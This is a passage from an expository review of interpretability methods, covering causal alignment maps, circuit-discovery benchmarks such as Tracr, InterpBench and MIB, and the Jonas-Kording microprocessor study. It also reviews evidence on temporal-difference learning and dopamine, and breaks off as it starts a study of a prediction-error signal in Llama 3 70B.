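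This standard is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to change an output. Different explanations can also be compatible. For example, a circuit with two inner variables and a version that omits one of them can both be correct. But many of the rival explanations here conflict, because they predict different results for interventions that the researcher hasn't yet tried. If x really travelled through the first two units of the three-unit network, removing the third would leave the output intact, but removing it reduces the output to zero.

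The pragmatic standard also excludes more than its defenders may expect. A researcher can control the verb through the false gender variable, but reading the variable's value during ordinary use would not help predict whether the verb will be singular or plural. A claim of implementation is about what the system does when nobody intervenes, so control alone cannot establish it.

### Simpler maps

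One remedy is to allow only linear maps, for the same reasons that favour linear probes. The experiments with Pythia give this some support. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see this as evidence for linear representation but said they could not justify the intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can itself learn part of the task.

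Some networks may represent variables in ways that the restriction excludes. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks encoded a symbol's identity in the direction of an activity pattern and its position in the pattern's size. No rotation can give each position its own coordinates in such a code. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, but researchers disagree about what counts as non-linear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues cite as a non-linear representation and Geiger and colleagues describe as linear but irreducibly multi-dimensional. Neuroscientists disagree similarly about regression from brain activity to a model's variables, with some considering arbitrary linear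 maps too permissive and others considering them needlessly strict.

Another option is to allow any map but prefer simple ones. However, nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy a map must gain to justify being more complex. Researchers who used probes had the same problem and never agreed on an answer. Simplicity doesn't settle the choice between algorithms either. In the experiments on tiny networks, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and it would be odd to reject a quite different account of a network only because it involves one more unit.

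Comparing results with those from untrained networks is more useful than a general preference for simplicity, and it is good practice for probes and rotations too. This comparison would have revealed the problem with the eight-layer maps, which scored almost perfectly on random weights. It is unlikely to detect parasite features, because training gives a network its well-organised directions for gender and number.

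### Evidence that the network uses the variable

Geiger and colleagues also consider restricting maps by what the system represents. A state could then be mapped to "pair 2 same" only if there were independent grounds for saying that it represents whether the items in the second pair are the same. That would exclude the 240-row lookup table, whose coordinates record the entire input. But such grounds are hard to find for a state in the middle of a computation, because its meaning usually comes from its causal role, which the mapping itself specifies. Some philosophers would also require the state to be natural, in a sense that excludes contrived combinations, but this needs a theory of naturalness that goes beyond the results of interventions.

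Harding's three conditions are easier to apply. The direction that separates sentences by gender carries information about gender, but the model doesn't use that information to choose the number of the verb. The exchange creates the connection between that direction and the verb's number. A researcher therefore needs evidence about whether the model uses the information when it runs normally.

Deletion can provide some evidence of whether a network uses a direction, but only if the researcher deletes the right thing. In the three-unit network with x = 5, suppose the researcher removes only the direction in which the first two units rise together. This sets their sum to zero and leaves their difference at 5, so h₁ becomes 2.5 and h₂ becomes −2.5. The output falls from 5 to 0, and the direction appears necessary even though the network does not use it. Removing both units leaves the output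 at 5. It therefore matters that the test on Llama deleted the whole plane and not just the coordinate that the researchers had exchanged.

A deletion that has no effect is still ambiguous, as with the silencing of LIP, because another part may hold a copy or take over. Researchers have observed such self-repair in language models. Deletion also can't be used to test a task that the model never performs, such as choosing verbs by gender. It is therefore most useful alongside successful exchanges. If the exchange succeeds and the deletion has an effect, the variable can control the answer, and the network depends in normal operation on the part that holds it. If the exchange succeeds but the deletion has no effect, a parasite is a serious possibility.

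### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation. They doubt that an explanation of one fixed set of inputs and outputs could offer more than the kind of control that any successful translation provides. But researchers almost never want to explain only a fixed set. They observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training, and they often can't define the task completely.

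The lookup table in the theorem is useless for this purpose because its 240 rows cover only mixtures of the sixteen known inputs. It has no rows for inputs in which arrows replace the faces.

Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the names task. They trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names. Its accuracy was low. Its success on ordinary test sentences had depended on familiar names, even though the proposed variable, whether the giver was named first, does not depend on which names appear. A random split into training and test examples would have hidden this, so the test set should differ from the training set in some way that is irrelevant to the algorithm.

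However, a high score on new inputs is not sufficient. The false gender variable also worked on held-out sentences, because the model has directions for gender and number regardless of the sentence. A stricter test is whether the variable predicts the system's behaviour when it runs without any exchanges. For example, if the coordinate found in Llama held the carry, the model's answer should usually be off by ten on sums where that coordinate took the wrong value.

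Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) have shown that variables found inside a language model can help with such predictions. According to Geiger and colleagues, the work used only linear maps, and the aim was to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task. In one kind of task, the model has to judge whether a price lies between two others, and a new version might give the prices in Turkish lira. Roughly, the model succeeded when it had matched the new input to the algorithm it already used. The variables inside it helped to predict when this would happen, including in cases where other prediction methods could fail. An alignment that passes this test is supported by behaviour that was not used to construct it. Neither the theorem's lookup table nor a parasite feature can be expected to have such support.

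## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

Researchers who study a brain or a language model usually can't check their conclusions against the right answer. They can do so with a system that people designed, or with a network built to run a particular algorithm. These tests can show whether a method misses something the system uses or reports something the system doesn't use. In the search for neurons that encode action values, for example, methods reported value signals in simulated neurons that carried none. Other tests use whole working systems.

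### A microprocessor treated as a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the state of every transistor. They treated the first ten seconds of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The games ran without a player because the simulation was too slow.

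Engineers know how this processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). Jonas and Kording asked whether each analysis led towards that description.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested lesions by locking one transistor at a time in the "on" state and checking whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game.

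| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 transistors do simple jobs that any game might need, such as helping to add two bits, although the usual reasoning would label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". A game fails without a given transistor if it needs that transistor's job while starting up, so the result is unlikely to carry over to a fourth game.

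**Tuning curves.** Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next.

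**Correlations.** Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors act independently. But the number that switched together was very different from what would be expected if they did. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of results in neurons and often take it as a clue to how neurons interact. The processor produces this combination with very simple interactions, so it is little help in working out what a system computes.

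**Influence between regions.** Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in five regions and used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. Some results were correct, such as the influence of the registers on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But during Donkey Kong the analysis also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

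Dimension reduction summarised the activity of all the chip's transistors in six components, which were then compared with 25 signals known to exist in the chip. Two components followed the two phases of the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but a clock sets the pace for every computation, so finding it doesn't reveal which computation the chip is doing.

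One objection is that a processor is unlike a brain. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and belong to a system that evolved and can often work around damage. Jonas and Kording accept this but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, deterministic and completely open to experiment. Their reply is good for noise and size but weaker for methods that assume nearby cells do related work, since those methods may suit brains better.

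The more important objection is that none of the analyses began with a hypothesis about what the processor computes. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and that the les results would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the processor was running. Their study is strong evidence that analyzing a large recording won't by itself reveal an algorithm. It is much weaker evidence against methods that test a stated model, and it gives no error rates because they had no way to score understanding.

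### Compiling a program into a network

Researchers can test such methods more directly on a network that contains an algorithm they chose. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and layers that transform the information at each position. The programs are written in RASP, a language that has an operation for each kind of layer.

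One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are *x*. For the input *x a c x*, it works in two steps:

1. Mark each *x* with 1 and every other letter with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. At each position, average the marks up to that point, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler assigns the first step to a layer that processes each position separately and the second to an attention layer. It also reserves a separate dimension of the network's activity for each result. A researcher can therefore check whether a method finds the marks and whether it finds them in the right place.

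Most weights in a compiled network are zero and its variables never overlap, whereas trained networks seem to pack many variables into fewer dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training them to work with fewer dimensions. The *x*-counting network did as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and those of the original was only about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network apparently stored the position as a single quantity. Even this limited training changed how the network represented a variable, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on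 compiled networks as a "minimum bar".

### Training a network to contain an algorithm

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, took a middle course between compiling and ordinary training. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a part of a transformer, then trained the transformer to meet three goals:

- It gives the right answers.
- When researchers exchange the activity of an assigned part between two inputs, the output changes as the algorithm predicts.
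- When they exchange the activity of any other part, the output stays the same.

The third goal was new. Networks trained on only the first two goals often used unassigned parts to help produce the answer, so the planted algorithm did not fully explain how they produced it. The collection has 86 networks, most of them based on compiled programs for tasks such as spotting spam keywords or removing repeated words. The 16 main networks met the second and third goals on every validation example.

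Semi-synthetic networks resemble ordinary trained networks much more than compiled ones do. For one task, Gupta and colleagues measured how far each network's distribution of weights was from that of an ordinary network, with 0 meaning identical. The distance was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the semi-synthetic one. They also removed the parts that a circuit-finding method had rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the results correlated with those of ordinary networks at 0.80 for semi-synthetic networks and 0.57 for compiled ones. Each semi-synthetic network is very small and runs only one algorithm, so a method that works on them may not work on a large language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these networks can't be trusted on larger models.

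The supposedly known workings of these systems are also open to some doubt. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, exchanging the activity of parts with no assigned role in the algorithm never changed the output. But setting the median such part to zero changed the output on 75 per cent of inputs. Either these parts contribute to the algorithm after all, or they supply a constant level that later parts rely on. Redwood Research avoids setting activity to zero because of the second possibility, which is more likely here because training allowed it. But the network was trained using exchanges, so it is bound to look right when tested with them and can't provide an independent check of that method.

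### Recovering the planted circuit

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to test methods for finding a circuit, the set of parts and connections that carries out a task. Earlier tests relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand. These are a poor standard for judging the methods because, in GPT-2, an early language model, some parts outside the published circuit for choosing the right name affect the output more than some parts inside it.

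They compared several methods:

- **ACDC** works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose replacement hardly changes the result.
- **Subnetwork probing** learns which parts or connections it can switch off without harming performance.
- **Attribution patching** estimates the effect of every connection at once from the network's gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. A slower version, with integrated gradients, averages over several steps.

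The score was the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection outside it. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from plain attribution patching about 91 per cent of the time. For attribution patching with integrated gradients, the figure is about 56 per cent, and the difference was not significant. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients are equally good, but 16 networks are too few to show that.

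The ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Training them to perfect scores left very small gradients, which probably made the gradient-based methods perform worse.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on language models that people use. It includes Llama 3.1 8B and three smaller models, with tasks such as choosing the right name, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding a variable.

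Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the first track measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when the activity of everything else comes from a different input. If *m* is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to the answer for that other input, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Suppose the margin is 4 for the whole model, −4 when all the activity comes from the other input, and 2 for the circuit. Then f is 6/8, or 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes and derive two scores. The first is the average of f, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The second is the average distance of f from 1, which is lower for circuits that behave more like the whole model. The second is more relevant to implementation, because a circuit can do the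 task better than the whole model by leaving out parts that push towards wrong answers.

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. But Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with a known circuit for the names task, and the methods ranked differently on that network. The table compares its results with those for GPT-2 on the same task.

| Method | Known circuit: ranking score (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance from whole model (lower is better) |
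|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, replacing activity with its average | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, using activity from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact test of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The exact test replaces the activity on each connection and measures the effect, which the attribution methods only estimate. It found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples, because it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss connections whose effect depends on other connections. The comparison covers only one network of each kind, so it can't show how often a faithful circuit is wrong,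 but it is a good reason not to assume that a faithful circuit is the correct one.

### When the algorithm is only a hypothesis

For the second track, Mueller and colleagues wrote down an algorithm for each task and scored methods by interchange-intervention accuracy. For multiple-choice questions, they proposed that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D, and the source question labels its options W to Z and has the right answer second. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer B, while replacing the base's letter with the source's should make it answer X.

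Distributed alignment search usually did best. For the position variable in Gemma 2 2B, it reached 93 per cent in its best layer. Choosing among individual neurons reached 84 per cent, and choosing among the features of a sparse autoencoder reached 65 per cent. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to re-describe activity using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Alignment search had an advantage because it was the only method that used the proposed algorithm to construct its features as well as to select them.

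When a model's algorithm is unknown, a high score supports both the method and the hypothesis about the algorithm, but a low score is ambiguous. For example, the methods did poorly at finding a carry digit in addition, and Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether the methods had missed the variable or the models did not have it.

Later work has improved the scores without removing this problem. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition based on the benchmark. One team combined several circuit-finding methods, and another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between data samples. The combined method raised the average faithfulness score on GPT-2's names task to 2.43, from 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. A circuit that exactly matched the model at every size would score 1, so the higher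 score shows progress in finding parts that help with the task, but not necessarily in describing how the model does it. Arad and colleagues give no scores for the new methods on the network with the known circuit. In the variable track, non-linear maps brought large gains, but these are hard to interpret because flexible maps can do some of the computing themselves. Barez and colleagues still listed evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems in 2026.

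### Missed connections and spurious ones

A single score can hide which kind of error a method makes. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, compared both versions of attribution patching with their own method, which predicts each part's activity from that of earlier parts and drops the weak links. They scored each method on Gupta and colleagues' networks by counting the connections that differ between the circuit it found and the true one, so missing ten true connections counts the same as adding ten false ones.

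Yin and colleagues' method was about as accurate as the other two, although it uses only recordings, not interventions. These networks suited the method because the order of the layers settles the direction of every link, and training had made the unassigned parts nearly constant, leaving little unused information to produce false links. Ordinary language models contain a lot of unused information, so a method based on correlation would probably find more false links in them.

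A common scoring rule can also hide missed connections. Most work on circuit discovery keeps all the outgoing connections of any part that has at least one connection in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested this rule on a core set of connections found by ACDC, which gave accuracies between 0.51 and 0.99 in different models. Keeping only the connections that ACDC had selected lowered accuracy to between 0.12 and 0.62. The drop was 0.22 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.85 in the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The larger model's circuit had looked nearly complete only because the scoring rule restored most of what was missing.

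## Temporal-difference learning in the brain and in a language model

Temporal-difference learning is a rule for predicting future rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it in the 1980s as a method for training machines. Many neuroscientists now think that the brain's dopamine system implements it, though after three decades of tests this claim has a serious rival. In 2024, researchers made a similar claim about the language model Llama 3 70B.

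### How the error moves from reward to cue

For the rat in the two-armed maze, the prediction error was R − Q, the reward it received minus the reward it expected. This is enough when the reward comes right after the choice. But animals also learn from cues that only predict a later reward, and when the cue appears, there is no reward yet to compare with the expectation.

Temporal-difference learning gets round this by comparing successive expectations. Each state, meaning each situation the learner can tell apart from others, has a value V, which is the total reward the learner expects from then on. When the learner passes from one state to the next, it computes the error

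δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

and then adds αδ to V(now). Here r is the reward received on the way, and α is the learning rate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments, and a monkey gets juice worth 1 a short time later. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and let all values start at 0. The value of the time before the light stays at 0, because nothing at that point indicates that juice is coming.

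| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On trial 1 the juice is completely unexpected, which raises the value of the wait from 0 to 0.5. On trial 2 the move from the light to the wait therefore produces an error of 0.5, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. From trial 3 the light itself produces an error. Eventually all the error occurs at the light and none at the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

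### The match with dopamine

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that dopamine neurons in the monkey's midbrain signal the temporal-difference error. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, did not respond to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (2005) describes how the burst of firing moves during training from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it.

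This is better evidence than most correlations between a neuron and a model, because the activity depends on both the reward and the expectation. A neuron that responded only to juice would also respond when the juice was expected, and would not fall silent when the expected juice failed to come.

Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and the activity of many of them doesn't resemble a prediction error at all. Dudhabhate and Costa write that the resemblance is clearest in neurons that project from the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens.

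### Triggering dopamine to cause learning

If dopamine is the error that drives learning, an artificial burst of dopamine should produce learning where there would normally be none. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013), using an effect called blocking. Rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water. For four more days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. Rats normally learn little about the light, even though sugar follows it every time, because the sound already predicts the sugar and leaves no error to learn from.

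Two groups of rats carried a gene that let the experimenters activate their dopamine neurons with laser light. On the days with both cues, the first group got a one-second burst of stimulation with the sugar, while the second got the same stimulation between trials. A third group got the laser but lacked the gene. When the flashing light later appeared alone, the first group spent more time at the sugar port than the other two. The difference was clear on the first test trial but fell just short of significance over all three trials.

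Dopamine also slowed the loss of learning. When the sugar stopped coming, rats that were stimulated at the moment they expected it kept going to the port more than the other rats did. They still went more the next day, without stimulation.

These experiments show that a well-timed burst of dopamine can cause learning, but it is less clear what the burst represents. In the equation, adding to δ has the same effect as adding to r, so the stimulation might just have made the sugar seem better. Steinberg and colleagues tested this by pairing stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water, and found that the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. This is evidence against that explanation, but it is also a slight problem for temporal-difference learning, because a flavour repeatedly paired with positive errors might be expected to gain value itself.

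*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which rats received artificial dopamine bursts while learning which events went together. The rats associated the cues with the particular events that followed, even when those events were worthless, and the cues themselves did not acquire value. If this is right, dopamine drives learning about which events follow which, and the single number V cannot represent that information.

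### Separating the error from value

Dopamine in the striatum often climbs slowly as an animal approaches a reward. These ramps could reflect either value or increases in value. Some researchers took them to mean that dopamine signals value, since value also rises on the way to a goal. But if value doubles at every step, going 1, 2, 4, 8, then its increases are 1, 2 and 4, which also climb.

Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, designed situations in which value and error should change differently. Mice on a wheel watched a virtual corridor move past at a steady speed and got water at the end. On some trials the scene jumped forward. A long jump and a short jump both ended 70 per cent of the way along. If dopamine signalled value, it should have stepped up to the same level after each jump and then climbed gradually until the goal.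 If it signalled the error, there should have been a brief burst whose size depended on the length of the jump.

The experimenters saw brief bursts that peaked at 2.25 times the normal ramp's peak after the long jump and 1.35 times after the short one. When the corridor stopped for five seconds, the signal fell to baseline, then rose sharply when movement resumed. Value should have held steady during the pause, unless the mouse thought the trial was over. The signal was higher when the corridor moved at double speed and lower when it moved at half speed, although each place in the corridor was still the same distance from the water.

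Jumps of equal length also caused larger bursts nearer the goal, which means that value rises more and more steeply along the corridor. An error signal ramps when value rises this way. On ordinary trials, the value and error models fitted the recordings about equally well, so the experiment could not have distinguished them without the jumps and speed changes.

The ramps also depend on the time between trials. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which mice had ramps only when this gap was short. A temporal-difference model can allow for this only by making the shape of the value curve depend on the gap.

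### Looking for the subtraction

The evidence so far concerns the error. To claim that the brain implements the model, one also needs to find the step that turns value into error. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for this step in mice, between the nucleus accumbens and the dopamine neurons that project to it.

The researchers first replaced the reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the accumbens, about as strong as the response to a drop of water. Over days of training, an odour that preceded the stimulation began to evoke dopamine, and omitting the stimulation produced a dip in dopamine. Both effects were small, about 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water. Meanwhile, accumbens cells with the D1 type of dopamine receptor responded more and more to the odour but not to the dopamine itself, as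 value should, because it predicts the reward without reacting to it.

The next experiment set this value-like signal directly. In mice with no training, Campbell and colleagues drove the D1 cells with seven patterns of light pulses, including steady trains of different strengths, a rising ramp and a falling ramp. For a value that changes continuously, with no reward, the error is

δ = dV/dt + (ln γ)V

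The first term is the rate at which value changes. The second is negative whenever γ is below 1, so a constant high value gives a negative error. Value should keep rising as a reward approaches, so a value that fails to rise is slightly worse than expected.

Dopamine followed the equation closely. It rose when stimulation began and dipped when stimulation ended. During steady stimulation it settled below baseline, and further below when the stimulation was stronger. A model that took one temporal difference of the D1 cells' activity predicted dopamine release on held-out data with an R² of 0.81 (1 is a perfect fit). Removing the difference made the fit worse, and taking further differences did not improve it. A pure rate of change (γ = 1) fit the data clearly worse than the full equation.

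The fit gave a γ of 0.53 per second, which would make a reward two seconds away worth 28 per cent of an immediate one. One earlier estimate from mice doing a task was 0.56, but another was about 0.9.

Bursts at the start of a signal and dips at its end are common in the nervous system, and a synapse that weakens with use can produce them. Campbell and colleagues argue that a single synapse of this kind could not cause the response below baseline, which makes that response the most specific part of the result. The D1 cells inhibit their targets, so they probably produce the initial burst indirectly, by inhibiting other inhibitory cells.

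In a final experiment with natural rewards, the researchers used muscimol, the drug from the LIP experiments, to silence the accumbens in mice that had learned that an odour predicted water. If the accumbens supplies V, silencing it should reduce the response to the odour, increase the response to expected water, and leave the response to unexpected water unchanged. All three happened, which is strong evidence for the same reason that the silencing of the superior colliculus was.

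### Learning backwards from rewards

The main rival account reverses the direction of learning. A temporal-difference learner works out what each cue leads to. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals wait for something important to happen and then look back for its cause. The animal learns how often a cue came before the reward, written p(c | r), and converts this into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

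p(r | c) = p(c | r) × p(r) / p(c)

For example, suppose a tone sounds ten times an hour and juice arrives five times an hour, always after a tone. Then p(c | r), the probability that a tone came before the juice, is 1, and the probability that juice will follow a tone is 1 × 5/10 = 1/2. In this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause. Juice is important in this way from the start, and a cue becomes important once the animal has learned that it leads to juice.

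Both theories predict the classic findings, including the lack of a dopamine response to expected rewards. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests for which they expected the theories' predictions to differ, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The table gives five of these tests.

| Situation | Temporal-difference prediction | Retrospective prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
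| Untrained mice get sugar water at random times | Response to sugar shrinks with experience | Response grows | Grew in every mouse |
| A drop comes after a longer gap than usual | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| The delay from cue to sugar goes from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little change | No significant change |
| The sugar stops coming | Response to the cue disappears as licking does | Response remains | Remained after licking stopped |
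| A second cue comes before the first cue's sugar | Dip | Smaller rise | Smaller rise |

Some of these predictions depend on what counts as a state, which the temporal-difference equation doesn't specify. The predicted dip at a second cue assumes that the learner treats every cue as the start of a new trial and stops predicting the sugar signalled by the first. A learner whose states recorded both cues would still predict that sugar, so there would be no dip. This is Pylyshyn's degrees-of-freedom problem again, since a theorist can adjust the states after seeing the results until the model fits.

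The result in the first row is harder to explain away. A reward produces the largest prediction error when it is completely unexpected, and the mice never expected sugar less than when it first appeared. They licked it up eagerly from the first drop, which suggests they didn't need time to discover that they liked it.

### Learning and the time between rewards

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) extended the challenge to the learning rate. Groups of mice heard the same short tone before the same drop of sugar water, but the gap between trials differed by group. The last column is the gap multiplied by the number of trials, which is roughly the total training time.

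| Gap between trials (seconds) | Trials before mice licked in response to the tone | Approximate training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 176 | 88 |
| 60 | 94 | 94 |
| 300 | 16.7 | 84 |
| 600 | 8.8 | 88 |
| 3,600 | 3.6 | 216 |

When the gap between trials was 30 to 600 seconds, mice learned in about the same total time regardless of how many trials they had. The 60-second group had about ten times as many trials as the 600-second group but learned no sooner. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with the 60-second gap and 3.6 with the 600-second gap. The rule did not hold for a one-hour gap, where it predicts learning in 1.3 trials.

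Several control groups ruled out simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly per trial as the ordinary 60-second group, even when they then stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. Extra tones during a 600-second gap did not slow learning. Chocolate milk during the gap slowed it only slightly, so learning speed depended mainly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

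When the experimenters withheld half the rewards at random, with 60 seconds between tones, sugar came about every 120 seconds. Mice then learned after 45 rewards instead of roughly 90, so they learned about twice as much from each one.

The retrospective account predicts this rule. In this account, the learner updates p(c | r) only when a reward arrives, but updates the overall rates of cues and rewards all the time. These estimates must all cover the same stretch of past experience for Bayes' rule to work. If rewards are ten times rarer, each one therefore has to change p(c | r) ten times as much.

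In temporal-difference learning, the learning rate α is a free parameter, so the rule doesn't contradict the equation for δ. Burke and colleagues tried a version in which α grows with the time between rewards. It scored 352.7 on a measure that penalises flexibility, where lower is better, compared with 347.2 for the retrospective model and 445.5 for the best standard temporal-difference model they tried. The adjusted model came close to the retrospective model, but its learning rate is taken from that model, and it still needed more total training time when trials were further apart.

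In the mice that got sugar on half the trials, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip at the missing sugar appeared only after about 107. In temporal-difference learning, δ should dip at a missing reward no later than it begins to respond to the cue. On trial 3 of the worked example, the light produces an error of only 0.25, but missing juice would already produce one of −0.75. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a modified model, in which animals learn that the reward will come before they learn when, might explain the delay.

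### Replies and remaining disagreements

Campbell and colleagues reply to the critics that the subtraction is built into the connections between the striatum and the dopamine neurons, whatever the best description of the animal's behaviour. This is a strong reply to the claim that dopamine never signals a temporal-difference error, but a weaker defence of the whole theory. Their experiments do not explain why learning should depend on the time between rewards, and they acknowledge that natural behaviour involves further circuits.

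Another reply comes from an experiment by Qian and colleagues, which *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) describes and disputes. Animals that have learned to associate a cue with reward lose some of that association if they also get rewards without the cue. Qian and colleagues found that the loss was greater when the extra rewards came without any cue than when a different cue preceded them. A learner that only tracks how often the original cue came before a reward should lose the same amount in both cases. A temporal-difference learner should lose more when the extra rewards have no cue, because they add value to the time between trials and the original cue then signals a smaller improvement.

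Defenders of retrospective learning reply that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike. Every cued reward would then have followed what the animals took to be the same cue, which would preserve the original association. This explanation is plausible, but it was added after the result, and they object to temporal-difference models being adjusted in the same way. Experimenters could test it with cues that animals are unlikely to confuse.

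Dudhabhate and Costa think that temporal-difference models can account for some of the exceptions. A steeply rising value curve explains ramps, and several value functions working in parallel can explain why some dopamine neurons respond to a change in the type of reward. They see no similar explanation for experiments in which dopamine supports learning without any reward, and they expect researchers either to improve the framework significantly or to abandon it.

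Neither account currently explains all the results, and their predictions still differ in several situations. Only temporal-difference learning predicts that the error should pass through the delay as it moves from reward to cue, as in the worked example, because the retrospective model doesn't divide the delay into states. The retrospective model also has no moment-by-moment subtraction to explain the response below baseline in Campbell and colleagues' experiment. However, the growing response to random sugar, the late dips and the effect of the time between rewards favour the retrospective model over standard temporal-difference models.

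### A prediction error in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the same variable in Llama 3 70B. The model played a simple text game. In each round it chose left or right, which led to one of two places but earned no reward. It then chose left or right again and received a reward that depended on both choices. Llama's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. It played 100 games of 30 rounds. Choices in the first seven rounds of each game were random, but the model often found the best route. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

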